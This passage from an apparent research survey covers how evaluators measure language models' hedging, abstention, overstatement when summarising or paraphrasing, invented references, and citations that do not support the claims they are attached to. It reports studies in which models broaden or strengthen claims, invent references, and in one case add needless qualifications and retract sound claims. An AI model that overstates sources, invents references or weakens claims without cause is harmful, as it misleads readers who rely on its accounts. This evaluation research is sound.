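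The researchers first estimated how sure a model was of each sentence in its answer. They sampled more answers to the same question and used a judge model to count how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the model's internal confidence in that sentence was 80%. They then averaged these values over all the sentences with a particular hedge. If sentences with "I think" averaged 70% on one set of questions, then "I think" meant 70% confidence for that model on those questions.

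These meanings were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, but less accurate on other sets. For GPT-5, the average gap between a hedge's meaning and the model's confidence in a sentence was 11 percentage points within a set and 26 across sets. The gap was larger across sets for every model. An evaluator who finds that "probably" means 70% in a geography test therefore can't assume it means 70% in a medicine test.

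The hedges also had similar meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest gaps across sets, at 12 points, but its hedges varied least in meaning. If every phrase expresses about the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict and the choice of phrase adds little information.

Most models seemed to rank phrases consistently from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For several models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge the model chose.

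This method measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong birthday ten times out of ten counts as fully confident. Liu and Cohan also told models to hedge when uncertain, an instruction users rarely give.

*Wrong with Confidence* examined hedges that models used without being asked to. Sadi and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before grading any answers. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that omitted its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody could be sure of the answer to the second version, so a good reply would ask which chief the user meant.

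The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The table shows how the outcomes changed.

| Outcome | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Abstained | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The bottom row shows that answers to incomplete questions were much less reliable. But the models also answered fewer of those questions, so wrong answers per 100 questions fell slightly. A report that gave only one of these figures would mislead the reader.

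Hedges gave users little warning of errors. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and wrong answers to incomplete questions were hedged about as often as other wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% against 40%), but hedging only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56). A user who ignored every hedged answer would avoid a quarter of the errors and lose about a ninth of the right answers. That is worth doing if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good.

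Several features of the study weaken this result. The raters put answers with "likely" or "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, so some answers not labeled as hedged expressed doubt. They agreed poorly on these labels at first, with a kappa of 0.50, but perfectly after they reread the definitions and graded the answers again. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats. The models also ran with thinking off or at its lowest setting.

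The study also offers little evidence about obscure topics. Models got 57% of specialist questions wrong and 34% of general ones, but the two groups came from different tests and differed in more than familiarity. Many of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to tempt models into common misconceptions. Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Without those, the error rates were still 55% and 29%.

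Sadi and colleagues list nine departures from their preregistered plan, including the corrected labels and a test of repeated questions that they never ran. They published every change, so others can check whether the conclusions depend on the changes.

### Rewarding abstention

Developers can reduce wrong answers without teaching a model any new facts. Kalai and colleagues tested one method on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave the first answer if they did or abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some right answers, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it. The method also can't catch an error that a model repeats.

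Training can use the same penalties as a test. If the reward is one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus three for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected reward only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The scoring rule also determines whether abstention training is worthwhile. When Fan, Hao and colleagues tested KnowRL, a form of abstention training, it reduced Qwen3-4B's correct answers by about 8 per 100 questions. If the rule deducts one point per error, the training was worthwhile only if it prevented at least 8 errors per 100 questions. If the rule deducts three points, preventing 3 errors would be enough.

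A fixed penalty for wrong answers also trains a model to use a single confidence threshold. A model that learns to answer only above 75% confidence will withhold guesses that some users would want, such as a historian looking for leads to check. Training with different penalties, each stated in the prompt, might teach a model to adjust its threshold. The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues would be one way to test whether it had.

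Developers can also train models to hedge in line with their confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a fine-tuning method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that improved this match. It could help models give useful answers that are too uncertain to state plainly.

### What short answers leave out

None of these scores measures overstatement, because a short answer has no source whose claims it could overstate. Jackson and colleagues required every question to have a single, unambiguous answer. That rule would allow a question about how many hives the island researchers observed (24), but not one about what the treatment does, because an accurate answer needs the words "appeared to" and a mention of the island.

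The only kind of overstatement such a test might catch is false precision, and the launch version of AA-Omniscience handled it inconsistently. In one example in the grading instructions, the reference answer for a company's profit is 28 million dollars and the model answers 28.1 million. The judge should mark this as partially correct, which carries no penalty. In another, the reference is 100 million and an answer of 100.2 million counts as fully correct. A model that invents a decimal place therefore loses at most the point it would have earned.

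An evaluator could add questions for which the source gives only an approximate answer. If the only recorded date for a chapel is "about 1850", an answer of 1852 is more precise than the evidence and should count as wrong. These questions would detect invented precision, but not overstated certainty, scope or causation. A model could correctly recall a study's number of hives, island and season, and still write in its next answer that the treatment prevents winter losses in honeybees.

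## Testing whether a restatement keeps the strength of its source

In the simplest test for overstatement, an evaluator gives a model one source and asks for a paraphrase or summary. The evaluator finds the source's main claim in the output and judges whether the model strengthened it, weakened it or left it about the same. For example, if the island researchers wrote that treated hives "appeared to lose fewer bees" and the model writes that they "lost fewer bees", the restatement is too strong.

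Peters and Chin-Yee used this test to measure scope, and Belem and colleagues used it to measure certainty. In both studies, most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Their results conflict on which settings make the problem worse.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models in 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Human coders labelled a text's conclusions "generalised" if any was a generic statement, a present-tense finding or a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if its conclusions were generalised and the original's were restricted. In one case, researchers reported that an operation on deep veins "was safe and could be performed successfully"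 in certain patients, and DeepSeek's chatbot described it as "a safe and effective treatment option".

The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. The range comes from 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalised conclusions. Each end of the range is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus those 20. DeepSeek had 46 such summaries after a simple request, which gives 26, and Llama had 93 after a request for accuracy, which gives 73.

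Comparing the total number of generalised conclusions in summaries and originals can hide errors, because a broadened claim and a narrowed one cancel out. Claude 2's summaries of 200 abstracts contained about as many generalised conclusions as the originals, but the model had broadened 10 abstracts and narrowed 13. The next table therefore counts only summaries that broadened a restricted abstract.

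| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The accuracy request, which told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion among the models that received it. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they didn't test that explanation. The effect was large for DeepSeek and tiny for Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the request than without it.

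They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse, which is true on average but not for every model. After a simple request, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 produced 30 and 31 more generalised conclusions than the medical abstracts contained, while the newer DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 26 and 21 more. Much of the trend comes from ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

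The coding also can't show that a summary overgeneralises if the source already has a generalised conclusion. This was true of 88 of the 100 general science abstracts, so only summaries of the other 12 could count as overgeneralised. If an abstract makes one broad claim and the model broadens three others, the label doesn't change. Coding each claim separately would detect those three changes.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly more general than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries. Other human writers may be less careful, as the exaggerated press releases in Sumner and colleagues' study suggest.

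Odds ratios like this one can make a difference in frequency sound larger than it is. On the medical abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3's 100 summaries had generalised conclusions after a simple request, compared with 20 of the originals. That is about four and a half times as many, but the estimated odds were 39 times as high.

### How to compare the certainty of two texts

Belem and colleagues score the change in certainty as δ = c(output) − c(source), where c is a text's certainty from 0 to 1. If the source's "appeared to lose fewer bees" scored 0.6 and the output's "lost fewer bees" scored 0.9, δ would be 0.3. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. They also report increases and decreases separately.

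They found no reliable way to score c for one text at a time, so they estimate δ by comparing the two texts directly. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, is given the source and the output as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to indicate which is which. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of five answers: A is clearly more certain, A is slightly more certain, there is no clear difference, B is slightly more certain, or B is clearly more certain.

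A judge model's ratings can depend on the order of the two texts, so the researchers run each comparison again with the order reversed. If both runs give the same result, they keep it. If the runs show changes in the same direction but of different sizes, they use the smaller change. If the runs differ in direction, they count the pair as unchanged. In the bee example, if the judge rated the model's version as clearly more certain in one order and slightly more certain in the other, they would record a slight increase.

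The judge agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did, although people often disagree about certainty.

### Certainty in paraphrases and news rewrites

Belem and colleagues tested five models on single sentences, which give a model little opportunity to add or drop claims. They used 397 research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they selected for expressing uncertainty. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed in either direction.

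| Model | Research: paraphrase | Research: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight. If we count only the pairs in which the judge found a clear difference, the figures for news rewrites fall from 44–75% to 4–16%. Under this stricter count, four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. An evaluator should decide in advance whether slight changes matter for the intended use, and report both counts.

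Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on research findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

A hedged sentence can gain more certainty than a confident one, so the choice of sources can create an apparent bias. The researchers checked for this by comparing equal numbers of the least and most certain research findings. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain findings, but models weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones. The choice of sources therefore doesn't fully explain why models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. Evaluators should still include both kinds of source, because a test made only of hedged sentences will show mostly increases in certainty.

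The researchers also tried larger or newer models from three developers on the news task. The decreases in the table are the total minus the increases.

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 75.3% |
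| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |

The two GPT models had similar total distortion but made different errors. GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, while the smaller nano model did both about equally often. Total distortion alone would hide this difference. The larger Claude model strengthened far fewer findings than Haiku, but still nearly a third of them. On X-ray paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better.

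Certainty changed less often in whole documents. It changed in 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match between 500 research abstracts and their paraphrases or summaries, and in 2–5% of the sentences it compared in 800 X-ray reports. In the abstracts, there were between 3 and 11 increases for every decrease. These results are more tentative, because the judge had to match the claims before comparing them, and the researchers haven't checked this version against human ratings.

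### Repeated paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in all, and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in research findings came in the first round, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. The share made less certain stayed roughly level for every model.

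One X-ray sentence began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. One restatement said the effusions "may be present", and the next said they "are present". A judge comparing only the first two versions might see no difference, so evaluators should compare the final text with the original source, not with the version just before it.

The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words per hundred words as the research findings, so the models had more hedges to drop. But the researchers had chosen half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty, so the loss of hedges may accumulate less in ordinary X-ray reports.

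### Possible reasons for the changes

Models might strengthen findings in news rewrites because journalists do. To check, Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on journalists' reports of the same findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of them, compared with 44–75% of the models' rewrites. The journalists had different instructions and may have read the full papers or interviewed the researchers. The sample covers only reports that human raters had matched closely to the finding, which may have removed some of the most distorted ones. The comparison shows that the models' rate is high, but not how people would do on the same task.

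Another possible explanation is length, since cutting a sentence often removes its hedges. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound certain, but several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

The second explanation was that a model strengthens claims it already agrees with. The researchers asked models whether they supported each research finding and how sure they were. They found no meaningful relationship between the answers and the changes in certainty.

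It is still unclear why models sometimes change the strength of a claim when they restate it. They may have learned the usual style of each kind of text, such as confident science news and cautious radiology reports, and apply it regardless of the source's wording. Preference training may also favour decisive answers.

Certainty changed less in X-ray sentences than in research findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has never read about the particular patient, so it has no familiar version of the claim to draw on and may stay closer to the source. If so, models are likely to restate obscure findings more faithfully than famous ones.

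The instructions given to the models may be a simpler explanation for part of this difference. The paraphrasing prompt for research findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the text, while the prompt for X-ray sentences did not. A model that can't reuse "these results suggest" must use another phrase, which may be stronger or weaker. To test whether obscurity matters, an evaluator should use the same prompt for well-known and obscure findings, and match the two sets for how certain the originals sound.

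### Conflicting results on temperature

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend zero for important summaries, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9–20% across models compared with a temperature of 1, and most of the extra changes were increases in certainty.

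Measures of scope and certainty can give opposite results for the same sentence. In an example from Peters and Chin-Yee's study, researchers had reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain type of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The present tense broadens the claim's scope, so the restatement counts as an overgeneralisation. But "suggest" makes the finding sound less certain, so a judge of certainty might record a decrease.

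The tasks also differed. A model summarising an abstract can reuse its sentences, including their past tense, and may do so more often at temperature zero. The models paraphrasing research findings had to avoid the original phrases. If a model's most likely alternative is a confident phrase, greedy decoding will choose it nearly every time, whereas a higher temperature will sometimes produce a more cautious one. A low temperature may therefore help when the most likely wording is close to the source and hurt when that wording makes a stronger claim, but neither study tested this.

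The models were different too, and the first result comes from only 400 summaries at temperature zero. A researcher could settle the question by giving the same models the same sources at both temperatures, with and without permission to reuse phrases, and scoring every output for scope and certainty. Until then, an evaluator should test at the temperature users will have.

The two studies also give different impressions of Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it because its summaries stayed closest to the originals in scope. In the later study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of three-quarters of the findings it rewrote as news. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different versions of Claude on different tasks. A model that did well on one dimension or task still needs testing on the others.

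### Prompts that balance the errors

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce distortion by adding instructions to the research tasks. They first told models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and then one to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. Models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them after the first two instructions, but did both about equally often after the third.

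An invented example with 200 pairs shows why an even balance is not enough.

| Result | Before the prompt change | After the prompt change |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement is stronger | 70 | 40 |
| Restatement is weaker | 35 | 40 |
| About the same | 95 | 120 |
| Stronger minus weaker | 35 | 0 |
| Share distorted | 52.5% | 40% |

Before the change, stronger restatements were twice as common as weaker ones. Afterward, the two are equally common, so the upward bias is gone, but 80 of the 200 restatements, or 40%, are still distorted. An evaluator who reported only the average change in strength would miss this and might conclude that the prompt had solved the problem. Someone who asks for a single paraphrase still has a 20% chance of getting one that is too strong, down from 35%, and weaker restatements elsewhere in the test don't make that paraphrase more accurate.

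The totals also don't show what happened to each pair. All 40 of the stronger restatements could be left over from the original 70. Or the new prompt could have fixed 60 of those and strengthened 30 claims that the model had previously restated faithfully or weakened. Comparing the results pair by pair would distinguish these cases, and reading any newly distorted restatements might show how to improve the prompt.

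General instructions leave many errors, so Belem and colleagues suggest checking each rewrite against its source. For example, a system could produce several paraphrases and reject any that a judge finds stronger or weaker than the original. They haven't tested this.

### Other ways to score claim strength

Counting hedges is quick and easy to repeat, but a claim can become stronger without losing a hedge. When researchers wrote "We show" that a single meal had a lasting effect, Gemini changed it to "Our analysis proves", and neither version contains a hedge. In the X-ray example, "could be" and "may be present" each contain one hedge. Hedge counts are most useful for finding sentences to check by hand.

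Trained classifiers are small models that learn from human ratings to score a text's certainty. Belem and colleagues tested two types on pairs in which other models had deliberately made a research finding more or less certain while changing as few words as possible. Both types usually detected the decreases but missed most of the increases. One gave a finding with the word "suggested" a 99.7% probability of being certain, which left little room for the score to rise when the wording became "strongly support" (99.9%).

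This is a serious weakness in a test for overstatement, because the test misses the more harmful error. The classifiers are better at comparing groups of texts. When the researchers rescored their single-sentence results with the better classifier, it detected fewer changes than the judge model did but still detected more distortion in research findings than in X-ray sentences.

An early version of the pairwise judge did better on a sample of these pairs, identifying 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It was less reliable when the certainty was meant to stay the same, finding a change in 13 of 100 pairs and contradicting itself on another 25. Some slight changes in the main results may therefore be false alarms. An evaluator can estimate how many by adding pairs that people agree are equally certain.

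Checklists replace one overall judgment with several specific questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about qualities such as accuracy and consistency, then score each output from 1 to 10 on every question. They then trained a small neural network on labeled English examples to combine the scores into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

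On answers in four other languages, their method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful answers) of 81.6%, compared with 76.7% for asking the judge model directly for a verdict and 77.5% and 78.1% for two earlier checklist methods. This suggests that most of the gain came from learning how to combine the scores, not from the questions alone. Burmese was an exception in a separate test of summaries, where asking directly for a verdict worked better.

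Sheth and colleagues didn't measure claim strength, and a faithful-or-unfaithful verdict has no place for a slight overstatement. But an evaluator could write a checklist for it, with one question for each way a claim can grow. For the island report, the questions might be:

- Did the model drop "appeared to"?
- Did it extend the finding beyond the island or that winter?
- Did it add a causal verb, such as "prevents"?
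- Did it make the difference larger or add a number?

The answers would show which kind of overstatement occurred. A comparison of certainty alone can't do this.

The RIGOURATE score of James and colleagues measures how far a claim goes beyond the evidence, not how certain it sounds. It is a continuous score from 0 (well-stated) to 1 (overstated). The researchers took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had eight models find the supporting text, tables and figures in the rest of each paper. The models then scored each claim, first using the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews. Seeing a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. The researchers trained a model on these scores to score new claims.

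The scores apply to authors' claims about their own work, and James and colleagues didn't use them to test restatements. An evaluator could test a restatement by scoring both it and the source's claim against the same evidence. In an invented example, if an abstract's claim scores 0.6 and the model's summary scores 0.2, the model has corrected an overstatement. A pairwise judge given only the two sentences would detect a loss of certainty but couldn't tell whether it was justified. Scoring both claims requires the full evidence, and for an obscure finding only the abstract may be available. A system trained on machine-learning papers may also work poorly on a study of bees.

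### When models weaken the claim

Some recent models instead understate the claims in their source. Liao and colleagues examined models' revisions of paragraphs from computer science papers. They counted unsupported qualifications and tracked whether the model kept, softened or retracted each original claim. A claim counted as softened if the model weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the model explicitly denied it or stated that nobody had shown it.

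When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the source claims and retracted 7.9%. No other model retracted more than 1%. The share of claims softened rose gradually across GPT versions, from about 15% for GPT-4o to 28% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12%.

Models added the most unsupported qualifications when asked to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise, far more than when asked to maximise the chance of acceptance. When asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of reviewers, Astra added about 80% as many as when asked to address reviewers' concerns, and it retracted claims just as often.

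That seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a request for accuracy made conclusions broader. But their models were older and were summarising, while Astra was revising a paragraph for its authors. A model could also make a claim both more cautious and broader, by adding a caveat and putting the finding into the present tense. An evaluator can't assume that asking for accuracy will change claims in a particular direction, and should test the exact wording that users will see.

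Repeated rewriting can also strengthen or weaken claims. Liao and colleagues had models peer-review a paragraph and then revise it in response to the review. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11–25% of the paragraph's original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the models only polished the paragraph in each round, they retracted almost nothing. Repeated paraphrasing had made the X-ray sentences more certain, so the instruction seems to matter more than the repetition.

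Whether a weaker claim is an error depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the authors claimed, so the model should keep even an overstated claim at its original strength, perhaps with a separate note about the evidence. Someone who asks for a revision may want the overstatement corrected. Two doctoral students compared Astra's changes to 48 claims with the full papers, and both considered 28 of the changes justified and 10 unnecessary. In one unnecessary change, Astra retracted a claim that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than others do, although the paper's readability scores confirmed it. Astra had seen only one paragraph, which didn't include those scores.

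The added qualifications were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong. Many of the redundant ones repeated a limit already stated in the source.

A judge model that rates a restatement's general quality may reward unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues had two models review the rewrites on a ten-point scale, then removed only these qualifications and asked for new reviews. The overall scores fell by 0.82 points on average. Part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts, since scores fell further when more words were removed. Readers in the small study, by contrast, had found the versions with the qualifications harder to read. To avoid rewarding unnecessary caution, an evaluator should ask the judge whether the restatement matches its source, and also count claims weaker than the source as errors.

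## Testing whether a cited source supports the whole claim

Many systems attach citations to their answers so that readers can check them, but a citation alone doesn't show that the source supports the claim. If a model writes that the treatment "prevents winter losses in honeybees" and cites the island report, the reference is real and on the right subject, but the claim is still too strong.

To test a cited answer, an evaluator splits it into claims and confirms that each reference exists. The evaluator then gets the full text of each source, finds the relevant passage and grades how much of the claim it supports.

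### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model writes that "a study of 24 hives on one island found that the treatment may reduce winter losses". An evaluator, or a model doing this step, could split the sentence into three atomic claims, meaning single checkable statements:

- A study followed 24 hives.
- The hives were on one island.
- The treatment may reduce winter losses.

The last claim no longer mentions the island. If extraction had also dropped "may", a judge would blame the model for an overstatement that extraction introduced. Extraction can also hide an overstatement. If the model had written "reduces losses in every climate" and the extracted claim were only "reduces losses", the judge would not see the inflated scope. Each claim should keep its hedges, population and conditions, even if that makes it longer.

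Easy details can raise an answer's score. If the model had written "prevents" instead of "may reduce", the report would still support the number and location of the hives. The answer would score two out of three, although its only important claim would be overstated. Grading the main conclusion separately avoids this problem.

The evaluator also needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues credited each citation only to the nearest claim sentence before it. When they extended this to five sentences, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation rose from 50% to 86%, because that model tends to put its citations at the end. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. That rule suits a model that cites once per paragraph, but it can also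 mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation belongs only to another sentence.

Suppose a model writes that the treatment is cheap and reduces losses, and cites one source for each half. Zhang and colleagues' judge reads all the quotes for a claim together, so it could pass this claim. Onweller and colleagues score each pair of claim and source separately, so both pairs could fail because each source supports only half the claim.

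### FActScore, SAFE and search snippets

Claim-by-claim checking became common with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a long answer into atomic facts and calculates the share that a reference source supports. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, followed in 2024. SAFE replaces the fixed reference source with web search. For each claim, a model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, then decides whether the results support the claim.

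SAFE's search tool returns snippets, the short extracts under each search result, instead of whole pages. This works for well-known facts, because many pages state them in a single sentence. On a niche subject, the evidence may be in a table or footnote of one paper. The number of hives, for example, might appear only in the island report's methods section, so SAFE could mark a correct claim of 24 hives as unsupported. A snippet could also end just before a sentence that limits the finding to one mild winter, so SAFE might accept a claim that is too broad. Fan, Delsad and colleagues describe both kinds of error in their paper on HalluHard.

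Recent models also do very well on these older tests. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 generation, gives rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five models on FActScore and two versions of LongFact. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models. LongFact's topics tend to be covered extensively online, so a low rate on LongFact is weak evidence that a model is accurate on obscure topics.

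### Confirming that the reference exists

Models sometimes invent references by combining real authors' names with plausible titles. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They used a program to search for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if the search found no title at least 90% similar. Of 331,809 references, 50% were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

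Recent references were especially likely to be invalid. The rate was 99% among references that the models dated to 2025, compared with 28% among those they dated to 2000. Many of the models finished training before or during 2025, so they could have seen few papers from that year.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar pattern across ten models and four academic fields. All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, with rates of 74% and 55% respectively. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of 42%, presumably because they come from a subset of the prompts, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure.

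Obscurity also seems to make models invent more references. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of references on major depression, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

A database, rather than a language model, is the right tool for checking whether a reference exists. Xu and colleagues gave the 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. Even with web search, the models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. They rejected 70% of the valid references and accepted 54% of the invalid ones. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they may be harder to detect than most.

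Databases also omit some real sources. In a sample of 75 references that Naser's program had classified as invented, a second check with web search found that eight were real. An evaluator should search by hand for any reference that a program rejects, especially on an obscure topic, where the source may be a local report that no database lists.

Naser also suggests keeping only references that several models produce independently. When at least three models produced the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. This filter suits famous papers but would remove many obscure ones, since it rejects real papers that only one model cites.

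### References that exist but don't support the claim

HalluHard (February 2026) tests both the reference and what the model says about it. In one of its examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only the reference would miss this error.

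The main benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The prompts tell the model to cite sources for its factual claims. Except in coding, the researchers tested 100 conversations per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. This limits the advantage of a model that makes only a few safe claims.

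To check a claim, the judge model searches up to five times, stopping once it judges the evidence sufficient. It can open web pages and PDFs, and it selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks separately whether the reference is correct and whether the content supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In the coding questions, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and the whole answer fails if it contains even one.

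The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
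| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It didn't reduce errors for GPT-5.2 on legal cases or for Opus 4.5 on coding. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, so the error rate for research questions isn't specific to obscure papers.

For the research questions, the separate checks show which errors remain after search. The last column gives the share of all claims whose reference was correct but didn't support the content, calculated as the overall rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

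| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Good reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 the share of claims with a good reference but unsupported content hardly changed. With search, its typical error was citing a real paper for something the paper doesn't support, which is harder for a reader to notice than a reference that doesn't exist.

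Fan and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers. Opus's lower rate may therefore partly reflect sources that are easier to read, rather than greater care with the same sources.

The benefit of search depends on the task. Xu and colleagues found that turning on search had no consistent effect on invented references, but they turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so they couldn't isolate the effect of search. They also asked for lists of references on a broad field, which a model can produce from memory. HalluHard used specific questions, which gave more reason to search for a particular source.

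### Full and partial support

Search and PDFs don't explain every failure. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical study, from September 2026, all 14 models had the relevant guideline sections, so they didn't have to search. The test had 222 questions, all written from those guidelines. A program checked whether the quotes the models attached to their claims were accurate.

A judge then compared each claim with its quotes alone. Depending on the model, the quotes at least partly supported 83–100% of the claims that had at least one accurate quote, but fully supported only 34–79% of them. The table gives results for six of the models as a share of all their claims, including those with no accurate quote.

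| Model | Accurate quote | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
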